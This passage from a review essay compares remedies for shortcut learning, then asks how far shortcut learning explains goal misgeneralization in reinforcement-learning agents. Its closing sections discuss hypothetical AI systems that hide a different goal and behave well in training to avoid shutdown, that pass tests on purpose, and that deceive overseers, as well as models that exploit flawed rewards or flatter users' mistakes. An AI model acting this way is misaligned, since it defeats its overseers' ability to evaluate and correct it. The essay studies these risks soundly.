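The remedies clearly beat ERM only on the toxic-comments dataset. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM there to the implementation, which drew extra examples from minority groups. Giving rare groups more weight can help on this dataset because all its groups appear in the training data, but that isn't possible for a hospital with no training images.

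WILDS and DomainBed also reach different conclusions about validation. Koh and colleagues chose settings on environments separate from both training and test, which worked at least as well as in-distribution validation. The number of environments may explain the difference. The camera-trap dataset in WILDS has 323 cameras, so a few can be set aside with little loss, whereas DomainBed's datasets have only a handful of very different environments.

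Koh and colleagues left datasets out of WILDS if accuracy barely fell under distribution shift, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often such shifts do harm. In one excluded dataset, the task was to recognize which objects appear in road scenes, and changes in weather and location made no substantial difference to accuracy.

### When group information helps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data. They distinguish four kinds of shift, using "attribute" for a property other than the label, such as the background or a patient's sex:

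- *Spurious correlation:* an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test.
- *Class imbalance:* some labels are rare in training.
- *Attribute imbalance:* some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- *Attribute generalization:* some values are missing from training altogether.

When no group labels were available for training or validation, the algorithms often improved worst-group accuracy for the first two kinds of shift, but made little difference for the third and none for the fourth. Balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, but did not raise it for the other two kinds of shift.

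Balancing the classes can help with a spurious correlation because the group the model does worst on often belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. Resampling by class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 74.3% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

The poor results for attribute imbalance may partly reflect the missing group labels. On MultiNLI, which Yang and colleagues put in that category, no algorithm beat ERM's 66.4% by more than half a point. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, group DRO used group labels and beat ERM on the same dataset by about ten points. Labels can't help in the same way with attribute generalization, because the training data contain no examples of the missing groups to emphasize.

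Group labels mattered less for validation. On six datasets, stopping training when accuracy on the worst class peaked gave worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points lower than stopping at the best possible moment. When training stopped at peak overall accuracy, the gap was 15.0 points. The worst-class rule needs only class labels, though its gap on CelebA was still 5.0 points.

On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were wrong. In medical diagnosis, this could mean more false alarms.

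### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Defenders of these methods, including Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues in 2025, reply that many benchmarks don't contain the shift the methods are meant for. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data also do better on the shifted data. When that happens, the shift probably hasn't reversed a spurious feature's correlation with the label strongly enough to put models that use it at a disadvantage. Such a benchmark can't show the benefit of ignoring that feature.

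*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses coloured digits to illustrate the problem. Adding an environment in which colour predicts the label correctly 70% of the time left a large gap between performance in the worst and the typical test environment. Adding one in which colour is correct only 20% of the time made the gap much smaller, because the training data then always included a reversed correlation. An average over test environments can also hide a failure. ERM's average accuracy of 52.0% on coloured digits is consistent with about 75% in two environments and 10% in the third.

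This reply is convincing for coloured digits and for benchmarks that only change the style of the pictures. It is less convincing for the tumour dataset in WILDS, where none of the three alternatives beat ERM even though in-distribution accuracy poorly predicts accuracy at the new hospital. That evidence is noisy, since scores varied by six to eight points between runs. Even if the reply is right, a developer whose model faces another kind of shift has little reason to use these methods.

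### Better methods or better pretraining?

Scores on DomainBed have risen a great deal since 2020, but newer methods usually start from CLIP or a similar model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task doesn't address pretrained weights, and warns that information can leak from the test environment. For example, if the pretraining data included many sketches, then sketches are no longer an unseen environment.

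To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how well CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before any fine-tuning:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle f_I(I), f_T(T) \rangle}{\|f_I(I)\| \, \|f_T(T)\|}$$

Here $f_I(I)$ is the list of numbers CLIP computes for the image, and $f_T(T)$ is the list for a caption such as "a photo of a dog". After fine-tuning on other environments, accuracy was close to zero on images with the lowest alignment and nearly perfect on those with the highest. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in a large pretraining collection predicted accuracy much less well than alignment did.

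Teterwak and colleagues then divided the images in five DomainBed datasets by alignment. On the well-aligned images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test environment. On the rest, every method did poorly, and the recent method CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of two older ones. So fine-tuning seems to have added little where pretraining had not already produced good alignment. But images with low alignment may also be harder to recognize, so the split can't establish that gaps in pretraining caused the errors.

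*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives more direct evidence because its experiments controlled the pretraining data. They used subsets of a web collection, each containing only natural photographs or only renditions (drawings and other depictions). CLIP models trained on one kind generalized to the other about as poorly as ImageNet models do. Broader pretraining is still a useful remedy. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the pretraining collection grew from ImageNet to larger and more varied ones.

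### Small datasets and medical images in 2026

Delzer and Bender tested remedies on datasets with much smaller minority groups than most earlier comparisons, in which those groups had dozens or hundreds of examples. In eight of their nine datasets, the smallest group had eight training images. They trained one ResNet-18 per dataset from scratch, then applied each remedy to it. Before correction, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, averaged over the nine datasets, was 64.7%. With true group labels, refitting the last layer raised it to 68.8% and group DRO raised it to 71.3%. Removing the spurious feature's direction from the network's activity gave 75.2%, and penalizing sensitivity to that direction gave 78.9%. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images that a teacher has labelled, reached 84.1%.

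This ranking favours counterfactual distillation in two ways. Its teacher network was trained on group-balanced data, which the other methods did not have, and Bender is one of the method's developers. Refitting was at a disadvantage because it had no held-out data. The networks had usually already memorized the 32 balanced examples, which left little error to correct. On the ninth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, refitting had 93 examples per group and raised the score from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to counterfactual distillation's 83.9%.

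Counterfactual distillation also failed on one version of a tumour dataset, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging the edited tissue images takes expertise.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods that split a network's final features into two parts, one to predict the label and one to predict the spurious feature. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the two parts. The spurious feature was line thickness for handwritten digits, the patient's sex for chest X-rays, and an artificial image filter for retinal scans. In training, it matched the label 95% of the time. The table gives the AUC when the correlation was reversed.

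| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalanced groups | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance-correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with disentanglement. Their results support this best for the retinal scans, where the shortcut was artificial. On chest X-rays, rebalancing alone matched the combination within the margin of error. The combination separated the patient's sex from the disease features more cleanly (a simple classifier could recover it 54% of the time, compared with 67% after rebalancing alone), but this brought almost no gain in diagnosis. On the digits, no method substantially beat ERM until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of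 training examples.

### What each remedy needs

The scores below come from different experiments, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Remedy | Information needed | Where it beat ERM | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the classes | class labels | CelebA, 57.6% → 74.1%, and CheXpert, 41.7% → 74.3% (Yang and colleagues) | MultiNLI; attributes missing from training |
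| Balancing the groups | group labels in training | chest X-rays with the correlation reversed, AUC 0.46 → 0.84 (Müller and Berens) | little gain on MultiNLI (Idrissi and colleagues) |
| Refitting the last layer | a small balanced set, preferably held out | follicles, 72.5% → 82.7% (Delzer and Bender) | almost no gain on some datasets with eight examples per group |
| Group DRO | group labels in training | toxic comments, 56.0% → 70.0% (Koh and colleagues) | the other nine WILDS datasets |
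| Guessing the groups from errors (Just Train Twice) | none in training, but group labels help to choose settings | CheXpert, 41.7% → 60.4% (Yang and colleagues) | CelebA, 57.6% → 48.3%, without group labels |
| IRM | several environments | coloured digits, 58.5% → 70.2%, with settings chosen on test data (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) | the DomainBed average with ordinary validation; nearly all of WILDS |
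| Matching features across environments (CORAL) | several environments | toxic comments, probably because of extra minority examples (Koh and colleagues) | no clear gain on DomainBed or the rest of WILDS |
| Disentangling features | labels for the spurious feature | retinal scans, AUC 0.74 → 0.98 with rebalancing (Müller and Berens) | chest X-rays, where some penalties did little without rebalancing |
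| Counterfactual distillation | an image generator and a reliable teacher | eight of nine small datasets (Delzer and Bender) | one version of the tumour dataset |

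## How well does shortcut learning explain goal misgeneralization?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions more likely if they led to more reward. Designers choose the reward, but they don't directly choose what the agent will pursue when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, can happen even if the reward was correct throughout training.

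### CoinRun

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

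An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with both visible and invisible coins. The agent earned nearly the same reward either way, so it had probably been collecting the visible coins by accident.

The agent generalized much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

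The two groups define the failure differently. Langosco and colleagues require low reward in the new environment and behaviour that looks goal-directed, which they express as

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path the agent took, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is its probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability under a mixture of policies that don't optimize anything. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorized a single route and got stuck had a 6.7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

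Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour must fit a different goal. The model doesn't need to represent that goal internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an even looser description, in which a model draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data". This would include a Waterbirds classifier that relies on the background.

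### From features to goals

The parts of the two problems correspond fairly closely.

| Shortcut learning | Goal misgeneralization | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Intended goal | Get the coin |
| Spurious feature | Proxy goal | Move right |
| Minority group | Situations where the two goals require different actions | Levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Models with equal in-distribution scores | Policies with equal training reward | Policies that seek the coin and policies that move right |

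The last row is underspecification, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes for agents in a lemma. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but conflict elsewhere, a training procedure that could return any capable agent that behaves optimally in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal. The lemma shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely.

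However, a goal ranks outcomes, while a feature is a property of the input. An agent can also pursue the same goal by many different routes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the problem in terms of shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

If the analogy holds, agents that differ only in their random seed should sometimes pursue different goals. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents in a simplified version of the maze and offered them a yellow gem and a green line. Most agents kept their skill, but many preferred the line and others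 preferred the gem. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

In CoinRun, by contrast, the agents failed in the same way across several seeds. This also fits the analogy, since networks may share a preference for features that are easier to learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 agents that learned to find objects in mazes. They trained 96 of these agents on a second object after the first. If the two objects shared a shape or colour, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which one feature suppresses the learning of another.

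Brown and Young's agents generalized more by shape than by colour, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result. So the analogy with shortcut learning predicts that some feature will dominate, but not which one. Brown and Young could partly predict which feature would dominate from the training history. A simple model that they fitted only to agents trained on one object also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. They used one network architecture and one seed per agent.

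A proxy goal may also be easier to learn because the agent achieves it more often than it earns rewards. Ordinary classification has no close parallel, since every example has a label. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests.

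### Searching for levels that separate the goals

If goal misgeneralization arises because exceptions are rare, finding more exceptions should help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a method related to worst-case training. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce such a mouse.

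Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the policy gets:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. A mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of about 1 in a maze with reachable cheese far from the corner. An adversary that selects for high regret will therefore keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. An adversary that selected for low reward might choose mazes with unreachable cheese, where every policy scores zero and the mouse can learn nothing. Regret is also zero in those mazes, so selecting for high regret does not favor them.

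They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward under any mixture of the allowed levels. Unlike group DRO, the method needs no group labels, but it requires a reward that is correct even in rare levels and an adversary that can find or create those levels.

Experiments in three grid worlds varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy. Ordinary training led to misgeneralization until this share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested generalized correctly at 1%. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and was given the best achievable reward in each one, generalized correctly in all three worlds at every nonzero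 share tested, down to 0.001%.

Developers usually have to estimate the best achievable reward. When the level-editing method used the best result seen so far in each level as its estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated the regret there. If the training data contained no such levels, the method worked only when its edits could create them.

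### Irrelevant cues for calling a tool

Reinforcement learning can also produce shortcuts in language models that use tools. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. The basic reward depended only on the final answer. In each run they added an irrelevant cue to one kind of question, such as a tag resembling a web-index entry on every factual question. They then added the cue to mathematics problems and measured how much more often the model searched the web.

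On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the web-index tag raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so a test of final answers would probably have missed the shortcut. Another cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, had a larger effect the more reliably it accompanied factual questions in training. On a harder set of problems, it raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points when the association held 100% of the time, 11.7 points at 80% and 0 points at 70%. Yang and colleagues see this as a threshold, though they trained only one model at each level.

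Cues associated with code had little effect on how often the model ran Python for factual questions. The model had become much better at factual questions during training but had hardly improved at mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model has to be able to use a tool well before it can learn a shortcut for calling it. This would differ from classifiers, which often learn the shortcut before the core feature. But search was the only tool the model learned to use well, so the experiment can't separate competence from other differences between search and Python.

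A reward penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary reduced the cues' effect to 0.3 points or less. The published results for this penalty cover only mathematics problems, and a model that had stopped searching would do equally well on those.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn shortcuts for individual decisions, but weaker evidence about their goals, because a model that searches unnecessarily is usually still trying to solve the problem.

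### Where the analogy breaks down

A classifier that mistakes a waterbird for a landbird gives one wrong answer, but an agent can take a long series of well-chosen actions toward the wrong result. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and scored far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did less harm.

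This contrast is not very sharp, because a classifier can also be competent at the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues suggest that the pneumonia detector of Zech and colleagues can be seen as having the goal of recognizing the hospital. The remaining difference is how much harm the competence can do.

Agents also influence the data they learn from. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start showed which of two exits was correct. Once an agent had learned to take a different path for each colour, its position indicated the correct exit and it no longer needed to remember the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents off their usual path, the agents could no longer choose the correct exit. The agent's own policy created this misleading correlation, whereas the designers created the one in CoinRun. This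 also differs from the copycat problem in imitation learning, in which the learner does not help to create the correlation (*Breaking Habits*, 2025).

An agent can cause the distribution shift that exposes its proxy goal. Shah and colleagues trained one to cut down trees that grew back more slowly as fewer remained. While the agent was unskilled, cutting faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly everything and then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. A fixed training set with balanced groups couldn't have included the relevant situations, because they arose only after the agent had become competent.

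It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent has the wrong goal or fails to recognize the right object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that part of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from how the agents detected yellow, which a computer image represents as red plus green. An agent that relies only on the green channel can't detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. Calling this a preference for yellow objects would be misleading. This explanation fits many but not all of the agents.

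The same question arises in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Adding a coin to the image made no discernible difference to its estimates, which were highest near the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. Apparently the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Neither result shows whether the policy network could detect the coin.

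Researchers could test whether a CoinRun agent can detect the coin but normally gives it little weight by looking inside its network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse toward cheese and identified 11 channels that track the cheese. Editing these channels steered the mouse toward other squares, but moving the cheese worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it. If a similar edit made a CoinRun agent go to the coin, that would suggest the agent could already detect it. A simpler test would be to retrain the agent briefly on a few levels with moved coins, similar to refitting a classifier's last layer. This test would need a control to make sure the agent hadn't just learned to detect coins during the retraining.

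The analogy is weakest for systems that recognize when they are being tested. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems. One does what its designers intended. The other has a different goal but behaves well during training because it knows its designers may shut it down if it doesn't. Both earn the same reward, and underspecification explains why training could produce either. But a fixed shortcut gives the wrong answer whenever a test breaks the correlation it relies on, whereas the second system could pass such a test on purpose. Training it on more examples that break the correlation might only give it more practice at passing.

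### One problem or two?

Shah and colleagues make the strongest case that goal misgeneralization is continuous with shortcut learning. They treat it as a subproblem of robustness. Two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and which one training finds depends on the biases of the training process and on chance. On this view, the same account explains how even a system that hides its goal would arise. The remedies overlap too, since more varied training data fixed both the CoinRun agent and many image classifiers.

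Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category with its own causes and dangers. In reinforcement learning, they can distinguish what an agent has learned about its environment from what it has learned to pursue. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. *AI Deception* (2025) goes further and describes the proxy as a persistent, independent goal that the system has internalized. It compares the system to a student who comes to value top grades for their own sake and cheats in the final exam to get one. A system with such a goal could deceive its overseers if it were intelligent enough and sufficiently aware of its situation.

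These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about how a wrong goal arises and the second about what follows from it. They do disagree about whether a trained network contains anything that deserves to be called a goal, beyond a set of responses to features. CoinRun does not settle this, because running through the end wall fits a habit of moving right at least as well as a goal of reaching the end.

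A level that requires a detour would be a better test. Suppose an obstacle blocks the direct path to the right-hand end, so the agent must first walk a long way left, and the agent has never seen such a level. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should take the detour, while one with a habit of moving right should get stuck against the obstacle. Success on many kinds of unfamiliar detour would be evidence for a difference in kind.

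Consistent preferences are weaker evidence. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. That is impressive, since training had never required the agents to choose between such objects. But a model that added up values for an object's shape and colour also described the agents well, and a classifier's last layer combines features in much the same way.

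Another test is whether the same intervention affects shortcuts and other misbehaviour differently. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave language models one of four faults and then trained them to respond consistently across different prompts or samples. This training barely changed the models' reliance on spurious correlations, generally reduced their exploitation of flawed rewards, and tended to increase their agreement with users' mistakes. But the models that agreed with mistakes had trained only on cases where the user was right, so "agree with the user" was itself a shortcut. Reliance on spurious correlations and agreement with users therefore responded differently even though both have the structure of a shortcut, so the results don't separate shortcuts from goals.

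For systems that might recognize a test, researchers could keep the task the same and change only the signs that someone is watching. A change in behaviour wouldn't be enough to show that the system is strategically pursuing a goal, because it could have learned those signs as an ordinary spurious feature. Stronger evidence would be that the system behaved well only when misbehaving would prevent it from achieving its goal, and adjusted when researchers changed those consequences in ways it hadn't encountered in training.
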